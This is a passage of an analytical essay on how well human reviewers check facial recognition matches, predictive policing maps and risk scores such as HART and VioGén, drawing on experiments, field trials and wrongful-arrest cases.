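Any face search, like the one that led to Choudhury's arrest, returns the people in the database who look most like the suspect. If the suspect isn't among them, the reviewer has to make some of the hardest comparisons possible with that database.

Suppose that one stranger in 100 closely resembles the suspect. A reviewer always rejects the other 99, but she mistakes a close lookalike for the suspect one time in five. With random strangers she makes one error in 500 comparisons, so a test would show her to be 99.8% accurate. A database of a million photographs, however, contains about 10,000 close lookalikes. If the software ranks faces well, all eight at the top of its list will be close lookalikes, and the chance that she correctly rejects all eight is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In roughly five such searches out of six, she would pick an innocent person.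 (This treats the eight comparisons as separate. A real reviewer who sees several similar faces together might become more careful.)

Suppose she recognises the real suspect 80% of the time. On the same figures, she says yes to the suspect 400 times as often as to a random stranger (0.8 / 0.002), but only four times as often as to a close lookalike (0.8 / 0.2). If a candidate is equally likely to be the suspect or a close lookalike before she looks, her yes raises the chance that it is the suspect to 80%. Using her error rate on random strangers would wrongly give 99.75%. The software has already used the resemblance to choose the candidate, and she is largely counting it a second time.

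Her check still has some value. When the software puts forward one false candidate, she rejects him four times out of five.

### How often people pick the wrong candidate

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on lists like those Australian passport staff check for fraud. The software came from Cognitec, which also supplies the British police database. For each test face, the software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar. The researchers then put an older photograph of the same person into half the lists. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the person or say that the person was absent.

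| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff, who used this software in their daily work, did no better than people who had never seen it, and staff with longer service did no better than newer staff. Anyone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud.

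The examiners did better because they picked fewer wrong faces. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong picks matters most for preventing wrongful arrests, but there were only seven examiners, and they still got about three lists in ten wrong.

Some of the conditions made the test hard. Two-thirds of the faces belonged to children, teenagers or very young adults, and the two photographs of each older adult were taken almost ten years apart on average. Time pressure was probably not the main problem, because in an earlier experiment 36 students with no time limit got only 45% of the older adults right. Police may have a harder task in one respect, since they often work from security footage instead of passport photographs.

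White and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the size of the database, suggesting that software searching millions of faces finds more convincing lookalikes than a human could. In older research, people chose from ten photographs that other people had selected from a much smaller set, and were wrong about 30% of the time. Ageing helps explain why the passport test was harder when the right person was on the list, but it can't explain the errors on lists where that person was absent. A larger database is more likely to include the offender, but it can also make the search results harder to review.

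Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, ran a test closer to a criminal investigation. They took surveillance pictures of two real suspects and found three similar-looking, presumably innocent people for each. They told 149 members of the public that facial recognition had suggested these people as possible matches. Participants could answer "none of them", which was right both times, but 74% picked someone in one case and 57% in the other.

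The study also tested whether irrelevant details affect the choice. In one case, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having convictions for similar crimes, one as being in prison when the crime happened and one as a former member of the Coast Guard. Among participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions. In the other case, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the man with the highest score looked most like the offender, but they were no more likely to pick him. The two cases used different faces, so the experiment can't establish that a criminal record influences people more than a score does. But it suggests a problem for searches of custody photographs, where a candidate's record may be easy to look up.

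These participants had no training and nothing at stake, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention test. An investigator about to arrest someone would probably take more care. But participants did not find most of the candidates very similar to the suspects, and a real database would often supply closer lookalikes.

The layout of the screen may also affect how often people pick the wrong face. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) modelled their experiment on the Italian police system, which always returns 50 candidates. They showed 180 untrained people a face for five seconds and asked them to find it in a list of 50. When the face was absent, participants wrongly picked someone from 28% of lists shown as a grid and about 40% of lists shown four faces or one face at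 a time. This was partly a test of memory, although participants could call the original face back up. Italian police operators can choose between a grid and a column of four, but few would guess that the choice might affect their error rate.

### When the software has already said "same"

Border gates and live cameras show the reviewer one pair of faces and the system's verdict. The danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence should lead to a different decision.

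*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments with 30 students in each. The students judged 210 pairs of photographs, 15 of which showed two different people. Each pair was labelled "same", "different" or "unresolved", and some of the labels were wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned the students about the wrong labels and told them to check every pair carefully. The students recognised 69% of the different-person pairs when the label was "unresolved", 70% when it correctly read "different", and only 48% when it wrongly read "same". In the first experiment, where the researchers told students to ignore the labels, a wrong label still reduced accuracy on different-person pairs from 69% to 61%.

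The third experiment most resembled working with a good system, because every "same" or "different" label was correct until the final block of 70 pairs. A wrong label then reduced accuracy on different-person pairs by 39 percentage points. But each student saw only one such pair in that block, so the figure is based on 30 answers.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, looked at why labels have this effect. They gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces and analysed the answers of the 343 who passed a simple check with celebrity faces. Without a label, volunteers said "same" for 19% of the pairs that showed different people. That rose to 25% when the label was "same" and fell to 17% when it was "different". Whether the researchers attributed the label to a computer or to another person made no difference.

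The volunteers remained about as good at telling faces apart as they were without labels, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before saying "same". Reviewers have a threshold of their own, and the software's verdict can move it. This is a problem for a force that lowers the software's threshold and relies on its staff to be strict, because each match the software reports may make them a little less strict.

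Both experiments used invented systems that were wrong far more often than modern software. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, addressed this by basing their labels on the output of a real system. Across five experiments, people helped by a system that was more than 90% accurate did better than they had alone, but worse than the system would have done alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even when the researchers placed those errors on face pairs that people usually judge correctly.

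The participants also overruled many of the system's correct answers. If they had always accepted its answers, they would have matched its score, so automation bias is only part of the explanation.

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports a similar pattern when only a tenth of the pairs showed different people, which is closer to conditions at a border. A plain verdict from the software made people more likely to answer "match".

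In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 participants pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a system that was right 92.3% of the time. They could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% before they saw the verdict to 78.9% after.

Participants made fewer errors overall by switching to the system's answer, which corrected 1,513 of their mistakes and turned 138 correct answers into wrong ones. But people whom the software wrongly matches depend on a reviewer to keep a correct answer when the system disagrees. On the pairs that the system got wrong, seeing its decision reduced the number of correct answers by between 31% and 45%, depending on how long participants had seen the faces. They were most likely to switch when they had been guessing.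 A police reviewer can usually look at the photographs again after seeing the system's decision, but participants could not, and a second look might have preserved some of their correct answers.

### Combining two judgments

The best evidence for human involvement comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips and colleagues, 2018), which found that combining a skilled examiner's judgment with an algorithm's could be more accurate than either alone. The examiners had months to study the faces. Carragher and Hancock point out that this method averages two judgments made separately, whereas a reviewer usually already knows what the software has decided.

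The result suggests that forces could choose better reviewers. Individual scores in the passport study ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues recommend selecting staff with a face-matching test, since length of service did not predict who scored well. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* supports this with a later experiment, in which people who did well with a system's help tended to be those who were already good without it.

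The second change is to keep the software's assessment from the reviewer for as long as possible. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and asking a second reviewer who does not know the first one's answer. These measures would help, but they would not make the reviewer's judgment independent of the software, because the reviewer still knows that the software chose every face on the screen. Software and people may also confuse the same pairs of faces, as Howard and colleagues note, so even a reviewer who did not know the software's assessment could make some of the same errors.

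Adding candidates who cannot be guilty would partly solve this problem. Police line-ups similarly place one suspect among people known to be innocent. A search list has no such people, so the force may not discover a wrong choice until after an arrest. Stewart and Kukucka suggest including, for example, a similar-looking person who died before the crime. If a reviewer picked the dead person, the error would be obvious and would not harm anyone living.

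### What officers did with alerts in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials. In 2019 they published an independent count of what officers did with alerts, separated by stage of human review.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts that Fussey and Murray could analyse | 42 |
| Alerts that officers judged not credible | 16 |
| People officers tried to stop but lost in the crowd | 4 |
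| People stopped whom the system had wrongly matched | 14 |
| People stopped whom the system had correctly matched | 8 |

Officers rejected more than a third of the software's alerts, so they did not accept everything it suggested. But nobody checked the identities of the 16 people they let pass. If the software was wrong about all 16, officers comparing the pictures caught 16 of 30 known false alerts, or just over half. If some of the 16 were on the watchlist, officers caught a smaller share.

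Fussey and Murray described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless something counted against it. This seems hard to justify when alerts lead to more wrong stops than right ones, but it would be more reasonable today, when nearly all of London's alerts are correct. But officers may not have become much better at catching the few wrong alerts by eye. In the year to September 2025, they let only four of the ten wrongly flagged people pass, though the numbers are too small to show a trend.

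An identity check cleared the 14 wrongly matched people whom officers stopped. Review as a whole therefore caught the mistakes, but only by establishing who the people were, after the visual comparison had failed. This may be good enough for a short street stop, where a wrongly matched person loses a few minutes and suffers some embarrassment.

In *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes drew on the London and South Wales trials to describe how the technology changes the officer's role. Police suspicion traditionally begins with something an officer notices. With a live camera, the computer makes the first recognition, and the officer interprets its suggestion and acts on it. The alert "primes" the officer to see a particular passer-by as a suspect. They also stress that officers' discretion shapes how police use the technology,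 so they prefer "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition.

Their account fits the experiments, though it does not show how many officers would have reached a different view without the alert. It also helps explain why a stop can go badly when the person protests. When an officer picks out a stranger herself, she knows how slight her reasons are, but she may assume that an alert rests on better evidence.

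### Arrests in the United States

In some American cases, the visual check has missed a false match and police have then arrested the person without making any other check. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes three cases from the Jacksonville area of Florida. Police there can search a database of about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving licence photographs.

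In August 2024, police in Jacksonville Beach arrested Robert Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. Face recognition software had matched him to video of a man trying to lure a child at a McDonald's. In another case, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car. Richardson says nobody tried to contact him or find out whether he had been in Florida. He lost his job and custody of his children.

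Even a perfect reviewer of face matches would have missed the mistake in the third case. A sex offender used a dating app to contact an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He sent the officer two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. The software correctly identified the man in the photographs, a 38-year-old supermarket assistant manager, and the sheriff's office arrested him. Anyone comparing the faces would have agreed with the software, because the photographs did show him. Police needed evidence about who controlled the account to discover the mistake.

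The sheriff's office that runs the database says that its results are never "matches" and that failures to investigate further are "a people problem". Biometric Update largely agrees, although it blames the police specifically. This is a fair defence of the software, which did what its makers intended in the case of the stolen photographs, but it does not support relying on human review, because the people who fail to investigate are the ones who are supposed to catch false matches. Police also could not claim that they didn't know they had to investigate further, since American law does not treat an uncorroborated face match as probable cause for an arrest.

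Police sometimes seek corroboration from a witness line-up built around the software's suggestion. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after software matched security footage to an old driving licence photograph of him. Detectives had shown his picture with five others to a security contractor who had seen the footage but not the theft, and she picked him. Her choice repeated the software's comparison using the same evidence, but in the police file it looked like a witness identification. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and Detroit later settled his lawsuit.

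A witness who saw the crime is a better check, but not by as much as police might expect. The software finds someone who looks like the offender, and detectives then ask the witness which of six faces looks familiar. An innocent suspect found this way is more likely to be picked than one police found by other means. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after the victim picked her old photograph from a line-up that followed a face search.

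### Why nobody knows the failure rate

The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, had counted 14 wrongful arrests in the United States by April 2026. Human review can therefore fail, but we can't tell how often from this count, because police do not publish the number of false candidates whom reviewers reject, and a reviewer who quickly dismisses a lookalike may leave no record. If software had put forward 28 innocent people whom police would otherwise have arrested, reviewers caught half of them, whereas if it had put forward 1,400, they caught 99%.

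The number of failures is also uncertain. The count of fourteen is best read as a minimum, because a wrongful arrest is included only if someone establishes that the person was innocent and that the police used facial recognition. Defendants may never learn about the search, particularly if the file mentions only a witness who picked them from a line-up.

Experiments can't fill this gap, because laboratory error rates depend on how often the right person is present and how closely the others resemble him. In the passport study the person was on half of the lists, whereas one estimate put fraudulent applications at about one in 400. White and colleagues suggested measuring errors at work by inserting known matches into the lists that staff check every day. By inserting known innocents as well, a force could measure how often its reviewers miss the right person and how often they choose the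 wrong one. This would cost little compared with the software.

### One officer with a phone

An officer using a handheld app photographs someone in the street, checks the result and decides what to do, without the separate operator who checks the results of a conventional database search. South Wales Police and Gwent Police introduced such an app in December 2024 to help officers identify people who could not or would not say who they were.

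The officer can take a second photograph if the first is blurred, and she can question the person. But she has little time, and participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment changed their answers more often when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. They did not accept significantly more of the system's errors, though the system made only two errors at each speed. The officer is also likely to use the app on people she already finds suspicious, and a match may seem to confirm her suspicion. No colleague who hasn't met the person checks the result.

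Whether a human check catches a false match depends heavily on what the officer may do when other evidence contradicts it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that arrests people for deportation, uses a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in a 2025 statement that ICE officials had said they regard an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate. An officer has reason to examine a birth certificate, since it can be forged or borrowed, but one who ignores it altogether gives up the kind of check most likely to reveal that the app is wrong.

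## How police use predictions about places and people

An officer can learn from a birth certificate that a face match is wrong, but can't check a forecast this way because the predicted event has not happened yet. Even afterwards, it may be unclear whether the forecast was right. If police patrol a street because software predicted a burglary there and nobody breaks in, the patrol may have deterred a burglar, or nobody may have planned to break in.

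An officer can still check the data behind a forecast. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), based on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland, describes a Monday morning in a Swiss police station in 2016. An officer loaded the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, a program that estimates where another burglary is likely to follow within 72 hours. The officer checked the data behind each alert and dismissed one because the break-in looked like the result of relationship troubles, not the work of a professional who might return. The other alerts went to the planners, each with a map and suggested measures, and then to local stations.

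This review was worthwhile, although the officer did not know whether another burglary would follow. The officer knew that PRECOBS is meant to find professional burglars working an area, and saw that this case did not fit. An investigator can ring a suspect's employer without understanding face-matching software, but this check required the case records and some knowledge of the tool's assumptions. A patrol officer who receives only a map with a coloured square has neither the records nor that knowledge.

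### What the designers of a crime map decide

PredPol, whose maker later renamed itself Geolitica, was the best-known of the place-based tools. It borrowed its mathematics from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the expected rate of crime in an area r at time t:

λ_r(t) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − t_i)).

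Here μ_r is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a term for each earlier crime there, at time t_i. θ is the number of further crimes each crime tends to trigger, and ω is the rate at which that effect fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, the effect of a burglary would halve about every seven days.

The software estimates these numbers from past data, but its designers decide which data it uses. PredPol left out drug crime because, as its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. This was a sensible decision, but no officer looking at the map would have known about it. Designers also decide whether to include crimes that residents report, crimes that officers discover on patrol, or both. PredPol used both, and Ensign and colleagues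 point out that it therefore predicted where police would record incidents, which is not quite the same as where crime would happen.

Someone must also decide how large the areas are and how many to flag. PredPol used boxes 500 feet across. The number flagged works as a threshold, but it usually depends on how many patrols a force has, not on how likely a crime is. For example, a force that can cover 20 boxes would get 20 even on a day when little crime is expected.

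Suppose a town has 1,000 boxes and one burglary a day, and the 20 flagged boxes contain 6% of the burglaries. Boxes picked at random would contain 2%, so the software is three times as good as chance. But an officer who watches one flagged box all day has about a 1 in 333 chance that a burglary will happen there that day. Nearly every shift passes without a burglary whether the software is good or useless, so the officer can't learn which it is from experience.

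### The test in Plainfield

In 2023 The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, published a test of Geolitica's crime predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Its reporters compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crimes later reported to police. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5%. They used predictions for places that police had not patrolled, so deterrence is unlikely to explain the misses.

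If more than 99 predictions in 100 fail, a person's presence in a flagged box gives an officer almost no additional reason to stop them. The invented town shows why this figure doesn't prove that the software was worse than guessing. Proving that would require knowing how often boxes chosen at random, or by an experienced sergeant, would have succeeded.

Plainfield's officers don't seem to have relied on the predictions. A police captain told The Markup that he did not believe the force had used the software very often, if at all, and that it had dropped the software for that reason.

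### How a forecast can confirm itself

Police collect some of the data for future forecasts in the places where earlier forecasts sent them. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac tested the possible effects by applying PredPol's published method to drug crime in Oakland, California. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016) reports that police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two parts of the city than elsewhere. Health surveys suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. In the simulation, the software sent police back to those two areas, and it would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*.

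This was a simulation using a type of crime that PredPol deliberately avoided, so it doesn't show what the product did in practice. Researchers including PredPol's founders later analysed arrests from an earlier field trial in Los Angeles. They found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when patrols followed the software and days when they followed analysts' maps. This is somewhat reassuring, but the software and the analysts could have shared the same bias.

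A feedback loop between patrols and crime records can preserve a false difference between two districts. Suppose an officer who visits either district has a 10% chance of discovering a crime, but the records show 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B because past patrols concentrated on A. If the force divides the next 100 visits in the same proportion, officers will find about six crimes in A and four in B. The records will then show about 66 and 44, which is still a 60% to 40% split, so the software will keep recommending more patrols in A even though officers are equally likely to discover a crime on a visit to either district.

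If the force instead sends every patrol to the district with more records, District A's count rises to 70 after 100 visits and 160 after 1,000, while the other district's stays at 40. District A then appears to have 80% of the crime when it really has half.

Ensign and colleagues proved that dividing patrols in proportion to recorded crime can eventually send them all to one district. If visits uncover crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, and the software learns only from those discoveries, the second district ends up with every patrol, although a fair division would give it about 52%.

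If each district starts with ten records and a single officer makes one visit a day, the model's average trend would take nearly 800 years to produce even a two-to-one split in patrols. Early luck would affect the split far more. Even if the two districts had identical crime rates, the split would settle at a random value, and in about a third of cases one district would end up with more than 61% of the patrols.

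Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because people can report them wherever the police happen to be. The model's formula gives the long-run share of patrols for the district with the 10% rate, depending on how much weight the software puts on residents' reports:

| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

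Only the last row shows the fair share, though a tool that relies heavily on reported burglaries comes close. But the model assumes that residents of both districts report crime equally readily. If people in one district have given up calling the police, relying on reports introduces a different error.

An officer on patrol in district A cannot see any of this. The software predicts that she will find crime there, and on one visit in ten she does. She would find crime just as often in B, but the software rarely sends her there, and nobody compares the two districts for her. An analyst with the patrol log could do so in a minute, by dividing six discoveries by 60 visits for A and four by 40 for B. Ensign and colleagues propose a similar remedy that only the people who run the system can apply, which is to correct the data going into the software without changing the software itself.

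### Durham's choice of errors

Tools that score people raise the same problem, with more at stake for each person. In County Durham, in northern England, police used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to predict whether people they had arrested would offend over the next two years, and how seriously. "High risk" meant a serious offence such as murder, robbery or a sexual offence, "moderate" meant only less serious offending, and "low" meant none. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, explain that a moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that aimed to reduce reoffending without prosecution.

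HART is an unusually open example of police choosing which errors a model should avoid. Sheena Urwin, the force's head of criminal justice, told the University of Cambridge that the worst error would be to forecast low risk for someone who turned out to be high risk. The builders therefore consulted the force and weighted the errors so that the model would avoid that mistake, even though this meant more false alarms.

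Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, tested the model on 14,882 custody records from 2013 that its builders had not used. The approximate results per 1,000 records follow.

| HART's forecast | Serious offence within two years | Other offence only | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 63 | 100 | 22 | 185 |
| Moderate | 49 | 325 | 136 | 510 |
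| Low | 7 | 58 | 240 | 305 |

The weighting had the effect the force intended. HART made about three of the most cautious errors (a high forecast followed by no offence) for each of the most dangerous ones (a low forecast followed by a serious offence). Only 2.4% of low forecasts were followed by a serious offence, so its makers described it as 98% accurate at avoiding the worst error.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because 88% of all the suspects committed no serious offence. It also leaves out the suspects HART rated moderate, who were the group eligible for Checkpoint and made up 41% of those who went on to commit a serious offence. Only about a third of the high forecasts were right. A suspect wrongly rated high could miss the chance to avoid prosecution because the force had decided, reasonably or not, that a false alarm was the less serious mistake.

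Overall, HART's forecasts were right 62.8% of the time, compared with the 68.5% its builders had estimated. It had rated as high risk 53% of the people who went on to commit a serious offence, below the estimated 73%. Urwin suggests that offending had changed since the years covered by the model's training data, with recorded violence and sexual offences rising.

Even from these results, we can't be certain who offended. Urwin examined three suspects whom HART had rated low risk but who later counted as high risk. Police had arrested one on suspicion of rape and another over sexual offences against a child, but took no further action in either case. A court found the third not guilty. Police may have been unable to prove real offences, or HART may have been right about all three.

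The one-word forecast also did not show how close some votes were. HART consisted of 509 decision trees, each of which voted for high, moderate or low risk. For one of these three suspects, 198 trees voted low, 196 moderate and 115 high. A custody officer who was told only that the suspect was low risk would not have known that low had beaten moderate by two votes.

### What the custody officer was supposed to add

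Durham never meant HART to decide alone. The model used 34 pieces of information, nearly all from the force's own systems, and had no access to national databases. Oswald and colleagues expected custody officers to have information that the model lacked, and to override the model when that information contradicted its prediction. An officer who learned of a conviction in another part of the country could override the model without understanding its 4.2 million decision points.

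The force asked officers to make their own forecasts without seeing those of the HART model. The officers' forecasts matched the model's 55.5% of the time. Officers avoided the extremes, rating 61.4% of suspects as moderate risk.

Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reports that after two years HART had been right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Neither did much better than forecasting "moderate" for everyone, which would have been right 48% of the time in 2013. HART's low-risk forecasts were clearly more reliable than the officers', with 78.8% correct compared with 66.5%.

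When an officer and the model agree, they are right or wrong together, so the whole 1.6-point gap comes from the cases where they disagreed, and in those cases they must have been right almost equally often. Officers would have made the forecasts slightly less accurate by routinely overruling HART, and would have gained very little by never overruling it. A way to tell which disagreements the officer was likely to be right about might have helped, but the published figures don't provide one.

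Durham police stopped using HART in September 2020. Thompson attributes this to the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and to meet legal and ethical standards. The criminal justice campaign group Fair Trials says the force had profiled more than 12,000 people by then. Fair Trials also quotes a 2017 study of the model, which warned that using postcodes could create a feedback loop if police responded to forecasts by concentrating on the highest-risk areas. The people who built and studied HART knew about this risk, but custody officers could do nothing about it.

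### Lists and scores in Chicago and Spain

In 2012, Chicago police began using the Strategic Subject List, which ranked people by their risk of involvement in violence. Ziosi and Pruss (2024), in *Evidence of What, for Whom?*, note that it covered likely victims as well as likely perpetrators. These groups need very different responses, but police could not tell from a high rank which group a person belonged to. According to Oakland North, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, learned that he was on the list when an officer came to his home and warned him not to commit further crimes.

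The officer at the door could have checked McDaniel's record and found no violence in it. But this would not have refuted the forecast, since the list was meant to identify people before any violence occurred. An evaluation by the research organisation RAND found that people on an early version of the list were no less likely to be shot than similar people who were not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The city ended the programme in 2019, after investigations found it inaccurate, ineffective and racially biased.

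Spanish police use the VioGén system to assess whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner is at risk of more violence. An officer interviews her and answers a set of questions, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the level if it seems too low. The New York Times reported in 2024 that police kept the software's level about 95% of the time.

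Accepting 95% of VioGén's scores might be sensible if the scores were good. According to Spanish government figures in the same report, about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. A judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed found that the system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk. Most women in the system get one of those two ratings, so many of the deaths would be in that group even if the ranking were useful. The figures can't show how many of the 55 women an attentive officer would have given a higher rating.

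VioGén's risk score also depends on the judgment of the officer who reviews it, because the software calculates it from her answers. If she misjudges how frightened a woman is, the software will repeat her mistake in an official score. To question that score, she has to doubt her own interview, and the score gives her no new reason to do so.

### What officers do with forecasts

Many officers don't much like these tools, so they don't always defer to them. For *The ‘uberization of policing’?*, Sandhu and Fussey (2020) interviewed 40 members of four British police organisations, including patrol officers, analysts and software developers. The title comes from a chief inspector who hoped that officers would take instructions from a phone as Uber drivers do, such as "conduct a foot patrol in this area for 20 minutes". He expected resistance and planned to award points to officers who followed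 the software's directions.

Some officers said they would switch the software on but rarely follow it, and others said they would turn it off. Officers often complained that it told them what they already knew, such as that shoplifting happens in shopping centres. Several acknowledged that its predictions could be biased, and one pointed out that records of stops and searches would direct police towards young Black men because police already stopped them disproportionately. Another described a feedback loop in which police go to hotspots and "hotspots get hotter". These interviews show only what officers said they did or would do, and officers who know about the feedback loop may not know whether it has distorted the current map.

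Officers do more with a score when they can see what went into it. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers in an English force that multiplied each offender's risk of reoffending by a harm score. The designers gave murder 100 points and burglary 40, and added up the points over a person's criminal career, so three burglaries counted for more than a murder. Officers could see the parts of the score and open the case files.

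In one case, officers found that a woman was on the most-wanted list because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, during a murder inquiry. Police had not charged her, and the designers had meant to count only convictions and cases still before the courts, so the officers took her off the list. In another case, a high score led someone to look again at a quarrel between two brothers. The history showed that one of them might really carry out a threat to stab the other. The officers at the scene had missed this danger, and the force put stronger safeguards in place after the review.

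These are good examples of review, and the second is also a good argument for the software. But Marciniak's interviewees were mostly enthusiasts whom the force had picked out as "power users", and they also described a pressure to act on high scores. A chief inspector feared that something terrible would happen and somebody would ask why nobody had acted on the score. An officer who ignores a high score may have to explain a death, whereas following one and finding nothing wastes some time. Officers worried about their careers therefore have a reason to share the designers' preference for false alarms over misses.

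Lack of staff also limits the response. The same chief inspector said he could manage perhaps the top one or two names, and chose between them on "gut instinct". The list might hold hundreds of carefully calculated scores, but his team was too small to act on most of them.

In an experiment reported in *‘Just like I thought’* (2022), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive system. Some recommendations matched the officers' professional judgment and others did not, and some came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their own judgment. The explanations made no measurable difference.

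This is selective adherence, which means following an algorithm's advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. It is better than blind obedience, since an officer with good local knowledge will reject some bad advice. But a forecast is most useful when it differs from what officers expect, and that is when they were least likely to follow it. If the officer and the software have learned the same prejudice from the same neighborhoods, they will agree, and the officer will take the agreement as confirmation.

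### Why ignoring a forecast is not oversight

An officer who ignores the software keeps her discretion, but whether this protects anyone depends on which forecasts she ignores. If 30 of every 100 forecasts are wrong and officers ignore half at random, they avoid about 15 wrong forecasts but also discard about 35 right ones, and about 30% of the forecasts they follow are still wrong. Review improves the results only if officers reject a larger share of the wrong forecasts than of the right ones, as the PRECOBS operator tried to do by going back to the data.

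An officer who switches off a crime map still has to patrol somewhere, and may well choose the streets where she has made arrests before. Those arrests helped to produce the map. The incidents she finds then go into the records used to make the next forecast, whether or not she looked at the map.

When officers ignore a tool without reporting it, its settings stay the same. The designers don't learn that a forecast was obvious, biased or impossible to act on, and managers can keep telling the public that an officer considers every prediction. If officers recorded each override and the reason for it, someone could look for patterns and fix the cause. Getting rid of the software, as Plainfield did, protects residents from its mistakes more reliably than leaving each officer to ignore it.

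### Which tools police still use

Most of the best-known systems are no longer in use, and none of those described here ended because a front-line officer overruled a forecast. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and part of its business went to SoundThinking, which sells its own patrol-planning product. Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025), in *RUDI*, report that Kent Police, like Durham, gave up its predictive software because of resources and costs. London's Gangs Matrix, which scored people on their likelihood of involvement in gang crime and largely targeted young Black men, ended in February 2024.

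Police still use prediction. In 2025, Amnesty International UK counted 32 UK forces that had used place-based prediction and 11 that had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour, though not all were still doing so. That August, the British government announced plans for an AI-assisted crime map covering England and Wales by 2030. Spain moved to a revised version of VioGén in 2025, the same year an EU ban on some kinds of individual crime prediction took effect.

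Police forces are also developing new person-based tools, with less publicity. Sayer and colleagues worked with two unnamed English forces in 2023 and 2024. One had already built a pilot model to rank suspects and estimate their future risk, and the other was preparing a business case for a model to rank the people likely to do the most harm. There was no national guidance on how to build such models, so each force had to decide for itself how many people it was willing to flag wrongly to miss fewer offenders.

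## What judges, caseworkers and immigration officers do with risk scores

Courts and child-welfare agencies record their officials' decisions, so researchers have been able to compare thousands of risk scores with the decisions that followed. These records provide the best test outside policing of the argument's fifth premise, that officials do not in practice make up for what they can't see or control. The results are more mixed than those of the face-matching experiments. Many officials depart from the scores, some for good reasons.

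### Four behaviours

If a caseworker saw a high score for a family and ordered an investigation, the agency's log would look the same whatever her reason. She might have read the file and agreed with the score, or followed the score even though the file contradicted it. She might have expected trouble from that sort of family and taken the score as confirmation. Or she might have doubted the score but not wanted to explain herself to a supervisor.

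An override alone doesn't show whether the reviewer corrected a mistake or rejected good advice. Identifying each of the four behaviours that weaken review therefore requires different evidence.

| Behaviour | What the official does | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Follows the output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision | She gets cases wrong with the output that she would have got right without it |
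| Rejection of good advice | Overrides outputs that are more reliable than her own judgment | Her overrides turn out worse than the outputs she rejected |
| Selective adherence | Follows advice mainly when it fits what she already believed | She treats equally good advice differently when, say, only the person's name changes |
| Compliance under pressure | Follows advice she doubts because overriding it is costly or risky | She follows it less often once overriding becomes easier or safer |

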